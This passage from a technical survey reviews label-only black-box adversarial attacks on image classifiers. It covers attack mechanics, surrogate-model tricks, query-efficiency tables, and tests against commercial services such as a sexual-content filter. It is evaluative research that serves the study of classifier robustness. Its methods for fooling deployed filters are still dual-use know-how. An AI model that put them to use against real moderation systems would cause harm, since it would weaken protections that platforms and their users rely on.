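The left side is the number of signs that match the gradient minus the number that don't. The term $\varpi$ adds up how far the attack's choice of blocks fell short of the best choice at each block size. If $\varpi$ is 1 or more, the theorem doesn't guarantee that even half the signs match. Because the theorem sets no limit on $\varpi$, it shows that good choices of blocks lead to a good direction, but not that RayS makes good choices.

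The experiments are better evidence. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, the average cosine between the search direction and the gradient's signs rose during RayS attacks, and DPAttack consistently outperformed both RayS and ADBA. A partial match can be enough, since earlier work on score-based attacks found that matching the signs of the largest 20 to 30 per cent of the gradient's components gave success rates above 70 per cent.

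The paper derives a lower query count for DPAttack than for equal pieces by assuming that the gradient's signs form coherent patches. But the researchers also found that the largest 2 per cent of gradient components change sign about every value in convolutional networks and every two values in transformers. An attack that flips runs of 14 values cannot reproduce this pattern. The analysis therefore cannot show that DPAttack recovers all the signs quickly. The attack's success suggests that a coarse approximation is often enough.

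### GuidedRay: reaching a chosen class at all

Almost any direction eventually leads to some wrong class, which is enough for an untargeted attack. But most sign directions never reach a given target class, so RayS may have nothing to improve in a targeted attack. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, RayS found no workable direction for any of 1,000 ImageNet pictures within 10,000 queries.

This problem comes from restricting the search to signs. HopSkipJumpAttack can start from any picture of the target class. A sign attack can use only the signs of the differences between that picture and the original, not their sizes, so the resulting ray usually misses the target picture. In the disc example, a target picture at the centre, (6.2, 1.6), gives the direction (1, 1), and that ray misses the disc.

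Such directions still work more often than others. Yuan and colleagues tested 5,000 pictures from each dataset, each with a random target class, and checked 200 points along every ray. The second column uses signs from a picture of some other class.

| Dataset | Picture of another class | Picture of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

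Trying many similar directions helps less than one would expect from these rates, because similar directions tend to fail together. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues formed sets of 200 directions by varying the target picture. When the variations were small, 38 per cent of the directions worked, but 27 per cent of the sets contained no working direction. When the variations were large, 40 per cent of the directions worked, and only 2 per cent of the sets contained no working direction.

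GuidedRay therefore makes large changes to the target picture. To produce each candidate direction, the attacker adds noise to the picture, rotates it, crops and enlarges it, or changes its colours, then takes the signs of the changed picture's differences from the original. They query one point on the resulting ray, at the same $\ell_2$ distance from the original as the changed picture. If the classifier returns the target class, the attacker finds the radius by binary search and continues with RayS's block flips. Otherwise, they discard the direction, even though it might have worked at another radius.

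Yuan and colleagues report that this one-query test accepted 47.2 per cent of directions on ImageNet. When they checked 200 points along each ray, only 10.1 per cent of directions worked. These figures are hard to reconcile, since testing one point should not succeed more often than testing the whole ray. The 47.2 per cent figure also conflicts with their finding that GuidedRay, given one target picture and up to 10,000 queries, found a workable direction for only 42 per cent of the ImageNet pictures. The 10.1 per cent figure is therefore more plausible.

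The next table gives targeted success rates on 1,000 pictures per dataset, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.03 for the two CIFAR datasets and 0.2 for ImageNet. For each dataset, the table includes the strongest competitor at 5,000 queries. Bounce is a 2024 attack that estimates the normal vector.

| Dataset | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
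| | Bounce | 3.7% | 10.8% | 41.5% | 69.5% |
| | RayS | 5.2% | 14.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | GuidedRay | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
| | Bounce | 0.4% | 1.8% | 11.5% | 26.1% |
| | RayS | 0% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| ImageNet | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| | HopSkipJumpAttack | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| | RayS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GuidedRay led at every budget, but the gap to its competitors narrowed as the budget grew. On ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack gained 10 points between 3,000 and 5,000 queries, while GuidedRay gained fewer than 5. The ImageNet limit also allows a change of 51 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which is four times the limit in the untargeted tests above and large enough that a person would probably notice.

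On ImageNet, GuidedRay's success depends mostly on whether the first stage finds a direction. It found one for 42 per cent of the pictures and succeeded on 40.2 per cent. Both figures rise with more target pictures. With 10 target pictures, GuidedRay found a direction for 75 per cent of the pictures and succeeded on 71.4 per cent within 5,000 queries, and with 30 it succeeded on 77.4 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues also replaced RayS's orderly flips with flips of randomly chosen blocks. On CIFAR-10, the success rate after 5,000 queries fell from 81.0 to 69.5 per cent, still far above the 38.9 per cent that RayS achieved with its usual start. Giving RayS the signs of one target picture, without varying it, helped only modestly on CIFAR-100, so most of the improvement came from trying many different directions.

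An untargeted version of GuidedRay starts from noise instead of a target picture. On ImageNet, with a limit of 0.03, it succeeded on 93.9 per cent of pictures within 5,000 queries, compared with 93.4 per cent for RayS.

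## 2024–2026: surrogate models and faster optimisation

Besides queries, GuidedRay needs only a few pictures of the target class. Several recent attacks also use a surrogate model. The attacker can compute the surrogate's gradients without any queries, but these gradients describe the surrogate's boundary rather than the attacked model's. The Biased Boundary Attack already used such a gradient, with a weight its designers chose in advance. The newer attacks differ mainly in how they determine how much to rely on the surrogate. ARS-OPT, from December 2025, changes the optimiser instead and works with or without a surrogate.

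### SQBA: the surrogate first, then the labels

*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) combined a surrogate with HopSkipJumpAttack in an attack called SQBA. SQBA starts from a picture altered along the surrogate's gradient. It then computes the surrogate's gradient at several points on the line from the original to this altered picture, and follows the one that brings the altered picture closest to the original. Averaged over 500 pictures, the gradient at the original pointed along this line, but the gradients from about a fifth of the way onwards were nearly perpendicular to it, so they gave the attacker new directions to try.

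When the surrogate's gradients allow only very short steps, the attacker switches to estimating the normal vector from labels. The first stage has already brought the picture close, so SQBA uses about a tenth as many test points per estimate as HopSkipJumpAttack. The formula has a weight for blending the two gradients, but the weight is always 0 or 1, so each step uses only one of them.

Park and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 pictures per network. An attack counted as a success if the $\ell_2$ length of the change was at most a tenth of the picture's. The table compares SQBA's success rates with those of the best attack without a surrogate, which was Sign-OPT at 100 and 250 queries and HopSkipJumpAttack at 1,000.

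| Attacked network | Surrogate | SQBA: 100 queries | 250 | 1,000 | Best without surrogate: 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | MobileNet-V2 | 38.4% | 52.1% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 60.5% |
| MobileNet-V2 (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 72.0% | 83.6% | 97.6% | 26.8% | 32.0% | 85.6% |
| EfficientNet-b3 (ImageNet) | ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 38.2% | 55.2% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 24.6% |
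| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | ResNet-18 | 65.5% | 69.2% | 80.9% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 40.8% |

Park and colleagues claim that SQBA succeeds about five times as often as earlier attacks at the two smallest query budgets. The claim fits three of the four networks. Most of this advantage probably comes from the starting picture. On VGG-16, 150 extra queries raised SQBA's success rate by less than four percentage points. The Biased Boundary Attack used the same surrogate on that network but started from random noise, and it succeeded on only 6.3 per cent of pictures within 100 queries. The comparison doesn't include an attack that only transfers a picture from the surrogate, so it doesn't show how much SQBA's queries add.

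SQBA assumes that the surrogate closely resembles the attacked model. The two networks in each pair in the table have different architectures but were trained on the same dataset. Adversarial training weakens the resemblance. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate and 1,000 queries, SQBA succeeded on 79.2 per cent of pictures against the ordinary ResNet-18, while HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 60.5 per cent. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the rates were 22.5 and 22.1 per cent, so the surrogate no longer gave a clear advantage. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is less effective when the two models' gradients differ.

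### A gradient for the ray distance

Prior-OPT, from *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, adds surrogate gradients to Sign-OPT. Sign-OPT minimises the ray distance $g(\theta)$, so the attacker wants to know how the surrogate's ray distance, $\hat g(\theta)$, changes as the ray turns. But the attacker finds that distance by binary search, and standard gradient software can't differentiate through the search.

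The attacker can get the same gradient from the surrogate's scores. Let $h(\theta, \lambda)$ be the surrogate's score for the original class minus its highest score for any other class, at distance $\lambda$ along the direction $\theta$. It is positive before the ray reaches the surrogate's boundary and zero on it. The attacker finds the boundary distance $\lambda_0 = \hat g(\theta)$ by binary search on the surrogate, then holds it fixed while differentiating $h$ with respect to the direction. The gradient is

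$$\nabla \hat g(\theta) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta h(\theta, \lambda_0)}{\partial h / \partial \lambda\,(\theta, \lambda_0)}.$$

Suppose the surrogate's boundary is the line from the earlier example and its margin is $h = 3 - 0.6x - 0.8y$. The ray along (1, 0) meets the boundary at (5, 0). Turning the ray to (1, 0.01) at the same distance lowers $h$ by about 0.04. One unit of distance along the ray changes $h$ by 0.6, so the ray can shorten by $0.04/0.6 \approx 0.067$ before it leaves the adversarial region. Dividing this change by the turn of 0.01 gives a slope of −6.67, the exact value that OPT approximated with many queries.

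The denominator is a single number, so it affects only the gradient's length and sign. Prior-OPT needs only the line the gradient lies along, because it measures the slope along that line on the attacked model. The formula requires the surrogate's scores to vary smoothly and the margin to cross zero at a nonzero rate. Both conditions usually hold.

Targeted attacks have an extra difficulty, because a ray that reaches the target class in the attacked model may never reach it in the surrogate. The attacker then uses whichever class the surrogate assigns slightly beyond the attacked model's boundary. If that is still the original class, the attacker looks for the first other class the surrogate assigns along the ray. The surrogate's gradient may therefore describe the boundary of a class other than the target.

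### Prior-OPT: measuring how far to trust the surrogate

The simplest way to use a surrogate gradient is to test it as one more direction in Sign-OPT, a method called Prior-Sign-OPT. Each of the $q$ directions gets the same weight, so even a good surrogate has little influence on the estimate. If the surrogate's gradient were exactly right, the estimate from 200 directions would still have a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07, with the true gradient.

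Prior-OPT weights the surrogate by what it is worth on the attacked model. One estimate works as follows:

1. Make the surrogate gradients and the random directions perpendicular to one another.
2. Test each random direction with one query, as in Sign-OPT, and combine the answers into a single direction.
3. Measure the slope of $g$ along this combined direction and along each surrogate direction, using binary searches on the attacked model.
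4. Add these directions together, each multiplied by its slope.

If turning towards the surrogate's gradient doesn't change the distance, the slope in that direction is zero and the gradient contributes nothing. If the distance changes in the opposite way to the surrogate's prediction, the attacker turns the other way.

With one surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of $c$ with the true one, the accuracy of the estimate is

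$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = c^2 + (1 - c^2)\,\frac{1 + \frac{2}{\pi}(q-2)}{D-1}.$$

A surrogate with $c = 0.1$ has a gradient 84 degrees away from the true gradient. With this surrogate, the usual colour image and 200 directions, the root-mean-square cosine is 0.104, compared with 0.029 for Sign-OPT. Sign-OPT would need about 2,560 directions to match that. Prior-Sign-OPT, with the same surrogate, reaches only about 0.036.

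The paper also shows that one surrogate improves the estimate whenever $c^2$ exceeds about $2/(\pi D)$. For the usual colour image, this means a cosine above 0.002, which is roughly the cosine of the random direction the surrogate replaces. This comparison is per direction rather than per query and ignores the extra binary searches, so a barely relevant surrogate can still slow the attack.

### When the two models differ

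The tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures show how strongly the gain depends on the surrogate. The table gives mean $\ell_2$ distortions for untargeted attacks. The attacks with one surrogate use ResNet-50. Those with two add SENet-154, another convolutional network, when the target is ResNet-101, and ConViT, a transformer, when the target is one of the other three models, which are also transformers.

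| Attacked network | Queries | Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT, one surrogate | Prior-OPT, two surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2,000 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| GC ViT | 2,000 | 35.8 | 29.1 | 16.2 |
| | 10,000 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Swin Transformer | 2,000 | 53.4 | 39.4 | 18.0 |
| | 10,000 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| ViT | 2,000 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 |
| | 10,000 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

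Using ResNet-50 as the surrogate cut the distortion on the closely related ResNet-101 to a third after 2,000 queries. It helped much less on the transformers, and after 10,000 queries the result on ViT was worse than without it. Adding ConViT as a surrogate restored most of the gain. With five surrogates, the distortion on Swin fell to 2.6 after 10,000 queries.

Prior-OPT's measured weight didn't always beat SQBA's simple switch. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate for Swin, Xu and colleagues measured distortions after 2,000 queries of 20.4 for SQBA and 39.5 for Prior-OPT, and SQBA was still ahead after 10,000. On Inception-v4, where the surrogate was more similar to the target, Prior-OPT was ahead throughout. SQBA also benefits from starting with an image made on the surrogate. When Prior-OPT used a similar start on Inception-v4, its distortion after 2,000 queries was 12.2, compared with 18.1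 from a random start, but after 10,000 it was slightly higher, at 4.5 compared with 4.0.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure* reports the best results against adversarially trained networks with two surrogates that were also adversarially trained. SQBA's tests against such networks used ordinary surrogates. An attacker can often overcome a mismatch between surrogate and target by choosing a better surrogate, but has to know or guess what kind of defence the target uses.

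### DEAL: learning to adapt in advance

*Decision-based Query Efficient Adversarial Attack via Adaptive Boundary Learning* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces DEAL, an attack that uses a local surrogate model called a boundary learner. DEAL initialises the surrogate by meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. Here, the new task is to match the decision boundary of the unfamiliar classifier under attack.

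DEAL's boundary learner can thus start out less similar to the target classifier than a fixed surrogate would need to be, but its earlier training must still prepare it for the new boundary. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues report success rates similar to those of earlier attacks, with up to 51 per cent fewer queries for untargeted attacks and up to 14 per cent fewer for targeted ones. These are the largest savings, so they don't show how many queries an attacker can expect to save on a classifier unlike those used in training.

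### ARS-OPT: estimating the gradient further ahead

A better optimiser can in principle make faster progress with equally accurate gradient estimates. Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT estimate the gradient at the current direction and step against it. Momentum methods also use earlier steps. Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a classic momentum method, uses them to predict where the search is heading and computes the gradient there.

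ARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, applies this idea to the ray distance. The attacker keeps the current direction $\theta$ and a momentum vector $m$, which starts out equal to $\theta$. Each round first mixes the two:

$$\tilde\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\, m.$$

At this look-ahead direction, the attacker tests $q$ random directions with single queries, as in Sign-OPT, and combines the answers into a unit vector $v$. Two binary searches then give the slope of $g$ along $v$. Multiplying $v$ by this slope gives the gradient estimate $g_1$, which updates the direction:

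$$\theta \leftarrow \tilde\theta - \frac{1}{\hat L}\,g_1.$$

The constant $\hat L$ is an upper limit on how fast the slope of $g$ can change. The attacker has to choose it in advance, and it sets the step size, so ARS-OPT doesn't need Sign-OPT's line search.

Because $v$ captures very little of the gradient, $g_1$ is on average only a fraction $A$ of the true gradient. This fraction is the mean squared cosine from the earlier accuracy formula, or 0.00085 for the usual colour image and 200 directions. The attacker divides $g_1$ by $A$ to get $g_2$, which is correct on average but very noisy, and uses it to update the momentum vector:

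$$m \leftarrow m - \frac{\zeta}{\alpha}\,g_2, \qquad \zeta = \frac{A^2}{\hat L}.$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ shrinks from round to round, following a formula from the convergence proof.

Suppose that, in two dimensions, $\theta = (1, 0.2)$, $m = (1, 0.6)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so the look-ahead direction is (1, 0.4). With exact gradients and a step of 0.1 times the gradient, an ordinary step from $\theta$ reduces the distance from 4.03 to 3.25, while a step from the look-ahead direction reduces it to 3.21.

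Like Prior-OPT, PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients and measures the slope along each one. It also estimates how much of the true gradient the surrogates capture and uses a larger $\zeta$ when they capture more.

### What the faster rate promises

Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of the algorithm, the expected gap between the distance and its minimum after $T$ rounds is $O(1/T^2)$, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. The idealised version uses exact values for some quantities that the practical attack has to estimate, and the proof assumes that $g$ is smooth and convex.

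As the discussion of Sign-OPT showed, a ray distance can't be convex unless it is constant. Convexity is a more reasonable assumption near a single minimum. With a flat boundary, for example, the distance is a bowl-shaped function of the angle from the best direction. But a deep network's boundary can have the separate pieces and corners described earlier, so the distance may not be smooth either.

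Even if the assumptions held, the rate would guarantee little within realistic query budgets. The bound depends on the product $TA$. For the usual colour image and 200 directions per round, it can't guarantee that the excess distance halves before about $2/A \approx 2{,}360$ rounds, which take more than 470,000 queries. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 would reduce this to about 660 rounds, but the published tests stop at 10,000 or 20,000 queries, which is at most 100 rounds.

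The same formulas limit the effect of momentum within those budgets. When an estimate moves $\theta$, it adds at most a fraction $A$ of that move, through $m$, to each later look-ahead direction. Over 100 rounds without a surrogate, this comes to less than 9 per cent of the original step.

### Separating the optimiser from the surrogates

Xu and colleagues compared their attacks with 13 earlier ones on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives mean $\ell_2$ distortions for the attacks that best show the two kinds of improvement separately. The surrogates were Inception-ResNet-v2 and Xception for attacks on Inception-v4, and ResNet-50 and ConViT for attacks on Swin. ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from a 9,408-dimensional subspace.

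| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | none | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| Prior-OPT | two | 3.12 | 4.90 | 17.98 | 18.33 |
| PARS-OPT | two | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 | 6.90 |
| ARS-OPT-S | none | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |

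Surrogates account for most of the gain in untargeted attacks. Without them, the new optimiser did slightly worse than Sign-OPT on Inception-v4 and better on Swin. In targeted attacks, the optimiser helped a lot, but the surrogates made little difference. In these attacks, Prior-OPT did worse than Sign-OPT on Inception-v4, perhaps because its surrogate gradients were often for the wrong class.

The optimiser's gain may not come from momentum. On Swin, ARS-OPT reduced the targeted distortion to about a third of Sign-OPT's, which seems too large a reduction for the small effect that the formulas allow. Xu and colleagues credit the look-ahead direction with avoiding local minima. Dropping the line search could have the same effect, because a line search rejects any step that lengthens the distance, while a fixed step can carry the attacker out of a poor minimum. Measuring the slope also shortens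 the steps near a minimum, which Sign-OPT can't do using only signs. The paper's ablation study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it computes how the theoretical bound changes with the settings and doesn't run the attack without momentum.

Restricting the directions to a subspace helped at least as much as the new optimiser in most of these tests. ARS-OPT-S had the lowest targeted distortion on both networks without using a surrogate, but on Inception-v4 it only narrowly beat AHA, which reached 8.12. In the untargeted test on the same network, QEBA's distortion of 3.66 was slightly lower than that of ARS-OPT-S.

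Xu and colleagues also attacked a CLIP-based classifier, comparing their attacks only with Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT. Within 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT brought 19.4 per cent of pictures below the distortion limit and ARS-OPT 30.7 per cent. With ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates, Prior-OPT succeeded on 73.4 per cent and PARS-OPT on 78.8 per cent. Adding surrogates therefore raised the success rate far more than changing the optimiser did, even though CLIP, unlike the surrogates, had not been trained on ImageNet's class labels. The researchers report that their attacks also outperformed the 13 earlier ones on CIFAR-10.

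### What the attacker sees and what the attacker already knows

An attack with a surrogate still needs only the top label from the attacked model, so SQBA and Prior-OPT would run unchanged against a service that hides every score. But the attacker also starts with the surrogate's information about how similar networks divide up the space of pictures.

Yuan and colleagues make this distinction when they class SQBA, DEAL and Prior-OPT as attacks with "additional attacker resources" and compare GuidedRay only with attacks that don't need them. GuidedRay's target pictures are also outside knowledge, and so is the choice of a low-frequency subspace, though of a more general kind.

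A surrogate is more useful the more closely it matches the attacked model. If the two models were identical, the attacker could prepare an adversarial example offline and check it with a single query. If their gradients were unrelated, Prior-OPT would work like Sign-OPT but waste some searches. The number of queries these attacks need therefore depends on how similar the two models are, as well as on how much each label reveals.

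In most of these tests, the attacker could download a surrogate trained on the same dataset and classes as the attacked network. A company's classifier may have private training data and its own list of classes. An attacker without a suitable surrogate could train one on the classifier's answers, as Papernot and colleagues did, but would then have to count those queries too.

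## What the query counts measure and what they leave out

Maho and colleagues summed up the first three years of label-only attacks on ImageNet in orders of magnitude. The Boundary Attack used about a million queries per picture, the attacks that followed used tens of thousands, and GeoDA used a few thousand. Maho and colleagues designed SurFree for fewer than 1,000 queries, a range in which nobody had yet reported results. DPAttack has since fooled ResNet-50 on 55 per cent of pictures within 50 queries. If these figures formed one trend, attacks would have become about 20,000 times as efficient in nine years.

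The query counts don't form one trend, because the attacks stopped at very different distances from the original picture. When the Boundary Attack stopped, its median $\ell_2$ distortion on ResNet-50 was about 0.12. DPAttack stops as soon as no colour value differs from the original by more than 0.05. Since it changes nearly every value by the same amount, its pictures can be up to 19.4 away in the $\ell_2$ norm, about 160 times as far.

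*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports how many queries several older attacks on ResNet-50 needed to reach the same distortion. For a median $\ell_2$ distortion of 10, the Boundary Attack needed 4,555 queries and HopSkipJumpAttack needed 1,752. Accepting a larger distortion therefore cut the Boundary Attack's count by a factor of more than 200, and switching to HopSkipJumpAttack cut it by a further factor of 2.6. HopSkipJumpAttack helps more at small distortions, where it needed less than a quarter as many queries as the Boundary Attack in tests by Chen and colleagues.

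### What else changes the count

Other choices can change the result as much as the choice of attack. Each row of the table holds the attack fixed and varies one other choice, as far as the published results allow.

| What varies | Attack and measure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | HopSkipJumpAttack on ResNet-50, queries to a median $\ell_2$ distortion of 10 | about 1,000 untargeted, over 20,000 targeted |
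| Norm | HopSkipJumpAttack on ResNet-50, queries to a median limit | 1,752 for an $\ell_2$ distortion of 10, 3,591 for an $\ell_\infty$ distortion of 8/255 |
| Attacked network | ADBA-md, mean queries to an $\ell_\infty$ distortion of 0.05 | 198 on VGG-19, 686 on ResNet-50 |
| Starting picture | Prior-OPT on Inception-v4, mean $\ell_2$ distortion after 2,000 queries | 18.1 from a random start, 12.2 from a picture made on a surrogate |
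| Research group | Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, queries to a median $\ell_2$ distortion of 10 | 4,555 for Debenedetti and colleagues, over 30,000 for Cheng and colleagues |
| Type of average | RayS on ResNet-50, queries to an $\ell_\infty$ distortion of 0.05 | mean 574, median 296 |

In the second row, HopSkipJumpAttack needed twice as many queries for the $\ell_\infty$ limit as for the $\ell_2$ limit. The two limits look about equally loose, since a change of 8/255 in every colour value has an $\ell_2$ length of 12.2. The gap between research groups is harder to explain, though part of it may be due to some improved settings that Debenedetti and colleagues adopted from later work.

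How a paper counts failures can matter even more. In Chen and Gu's test on Inception-v3, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 23.7 per cent of pictures and used 652 queries on average, while RayS succeeded on 98.9 per cent and used 748. These averages cover only successful attacks. If each failure counts as the full budget of 10,000 queries, the averages become about 7,800 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 850 for RayS.

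The rerun by Debenedetti and colleagues gives another reason to doubt HopSkipJumpAttack's low success rate in that test. In the rerun, the attack brought half of the pictures within 8/255 after 3,591 queries on ResNet-50. Chen and Gu had reported success on only 19.9 per cent, even with a looser limit and up to 10,000 queries.

### A ranking that reverses

The choice of threshold can decide which of two attacks needs fewer queries. In the ResNet-50 comparison by Reza and colleagues, the Triangle Attack had a lower median $\ell_2$ distortion than SurFree after 1,000 queries, 6.26 compared with 8.44. But SurFree reached 2.65 after 5,000 queries, while the Triangle Attack was still at 4.73 after 20,000.

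Which attack needs fewer queries can depend on the target distortion. In the same runs, the Triangle Attack reaches a median distortion of 7 in fewer than 1,000 queries, while SurFree needs more. But SurFree reaches a median distortion of 3 in fewer than 5,000 queries, and the Triangle Attack has not reached it after 20,000.

The ranking of RayS and HopSkipJumpAttack also depends on the query budget. Debenedetti and colleagues found that RayS needed 328 queries to reach a median $\ell_\infty$ distortion of 8/255, about a tenth as many as HopSkipJumpAttack. But RayS keeps only sign flips that help immediately, and it fails to find very small changes. With a large enough budget, HopSkipJumpAttack does better.

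### Independent comparisons

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) collects published results for 20 attacks, seven of them label-only, and runs no tests of its own. It sorts the results by what counted as success: whether the label had to be wrong, whether the attack had to stay within a query limit, and whether the picture had to stay within a distance limit. By its classification, the seven label-only papers used five different combinations of these requirements.

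Two score-based attacks, ZO-ADMM and Square Attack, succeeded on 100 per cent and 92.2 per cent of pictures respectively against Inception-v3. Square Attack had to stay within an $\ell_2$ distance of 5, while ZO-ADMM had no distance limit, so ZO-ADMM's higher success rate doesn't show that it is stronger.

Among label-only attacks, Mahmood and Rathbun rate RayS best in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and SurFree the most query-efficient in the $\ell_2$ norm, with a 90 per cent success rate after 500 queries. The $\ell_2$ ranking is unreliable because they list SurFree's results as targeted, but Maho and colleagues looked for any wrong label.

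The distance limits in their table also seem to use different units, with 30 for SurFree and 0.001 for QEBA. Changing even one colour value by one step out of 255 takes an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.004, so QEBA's figure is probably a mean squared error, which would correspond to an $\ell_2$ distance of 12.3 for the usual colour image. The table also contains two success rates for QEBA under identical settings, 82 and 74 per cent, taken from different papers, so two tests of one attack can evidently differ by eight percentage points.

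For *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 13 label-only attacks themselves, after rewriting them to share as much code as possible so that they differ only in their core steps. They attacked eight ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-10 networks, some of them adversarially trained, with targeted and untargeted goals in both norms, for a total of 630 evaluations.

On ResNet-50, an attack called CISA had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries for both goals and both norms. CISA uses a surrogate model, so it starts with information that most of its competitors lack. RayS did best among the random-search attacks. In the untargeted $\ell_\infty$ test, random-search attacks generally needed fewer queries than gradient-estimating ones, and OPT and Sign-OPT still had large distortions after many queries. That test puts some attacks at a disadvantage, because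 Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks in both norms even if they were designed for only one.

They also checked whether the choice of pictures affects the ranking. They drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with one picture from each class. The results varied little between sets, and the attacks ranked in the same order, although results for individual pictures varied a great deal. A test on 1,000 pictures is therefore fairly safe from error due to the choice of pictures, but many papers in this history used between 50 and 350.

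The attacked network mattered too. Zheng and colleagues measured difficulty by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. By this measure, ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network, and the transformer ViT-B/16 were harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 for most attacks. Query counts from ResNet-50, the most common test network in this literature, may therefore underestimate how many queries newer networks require.

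Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the decision boundaries. They plotted flat slices through the input space and found large unbroken regions for the newer networks and small fragments for the older ones. This is weak evidence, since each slice passes through only three images and covers two of the 150,528 dimensions.

They used similar plots to study pictures that were hard for every attack, and concluded that these pictures lie far from the boundary. This must be true to some extent, because the distance to the boundary is the smallest distortion that can change the label. If that distance exceeds the limit, no attack can succeed, however many queries it makes.

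BlackboxBench covers no attacks published after 2023 and leaves out SurFree and AHA. For ADBA, GuidedRay, DPAttack, Prior-OPT and ARS-OPT, the available figures come from the researchers who designed them or from researchers presenting a competing attack. No independent rerun from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. New papers still compare their attacks with old ones. *Contract And Conquer* (2026), which introduces a new attack, treats HopSkipJumpAttack, Sign-OPT and GeoDA as the competitive label-only benchmarks, though all three date from 2019 or 2020.

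A rerun would be possible, since *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* comes with public code for its attack and for every attack it was compared with. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a benchmark of 102 attacks that use gradients, tested on nine networks, suggests that a rerun would also be worthwhile. One attack, APGD, achieved optimal or nearly optimal results with its original code but did far worse in a widely used software library. If implementations of label-only attacks differ as much, that could explain some of the contradictions between papers.

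### Whether services return only a label

Several of the deployed services that researchers attacked revealed scores, although Brendel and colleagues justified label-only attacks partly by claiming that such systems rarely do. Clarifai returned a confidence score with each name, and Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision using the scores it returned. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a commercial filter for sexual content that rates each picture from 1, "highly unlikely", to 5, "highly likely", and reduced the ratings to two labels by treating 4 and 5 as flagged. These tests date from 2023 or earlier, and the companies may since have changed what their services return.

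The assumption that an attacker sees only the top label fits finished products better than services sold to developers. Debenedetti and colleagues give the examples of a social network that filters uploads and a phone that recognises its owner. A user can see whether the network accepts a picture or the phone unlocks, but neither product has to display a score.

Real services also restrict what an attacker can send. They usually expect pictures with 256 possible values per colour, so the smallest change is 1/255, while many laboratory attacks rely on much finer steps. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore limited RayS to steps of 1/255 for the commercial filter. On 200 pictures, it reached a median distortion of 32/255 after 172 flagged queries. On the laboratory network, it had reached 8/255 after 244 flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues think the coarser steps explain much of the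 difference. A change of 32/255 is noticeable, though a person can still tell what the picture shows.

### When labels are random

Nearly every attack in this history assumes that a classifier always gives the same answer for the same picture. The answers can vary if the service switches between models, or if a defender adds noise to the input, crops it at random or turns off random parts of the network.

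A single wrong label can make a binary search end in the wrong place. In the plane, the search from (10, 0) queries the points at 5 and 2.5 along the axis. Suppose the classifier wrongly returns "adversarial" at 2.5. The attacker then discards everything further out, including the true boundary at 5. If the classifier correctly returns "not adversarial" for every later query, the search ends at 2.5 with a picture that the classifier normally labels correctly.

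Such errors are likely even when few labels are wrong. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, HopSkipJumpAttack's search takes 15 queries. If each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, 54 per cent of searches contain at least one wrong answer. Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer reduces this to 10 per cent but triples the number of queries. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, 35 per cent of searches still contain at least one wrong majority answer.

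Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, adapted HopSkipJumpAttack to random labels. They assume that the probability of the original label rises along the search line in an S-shaped curve,

$$p(x) = \epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)\,\sigma\big(s(x - z)\big).$$

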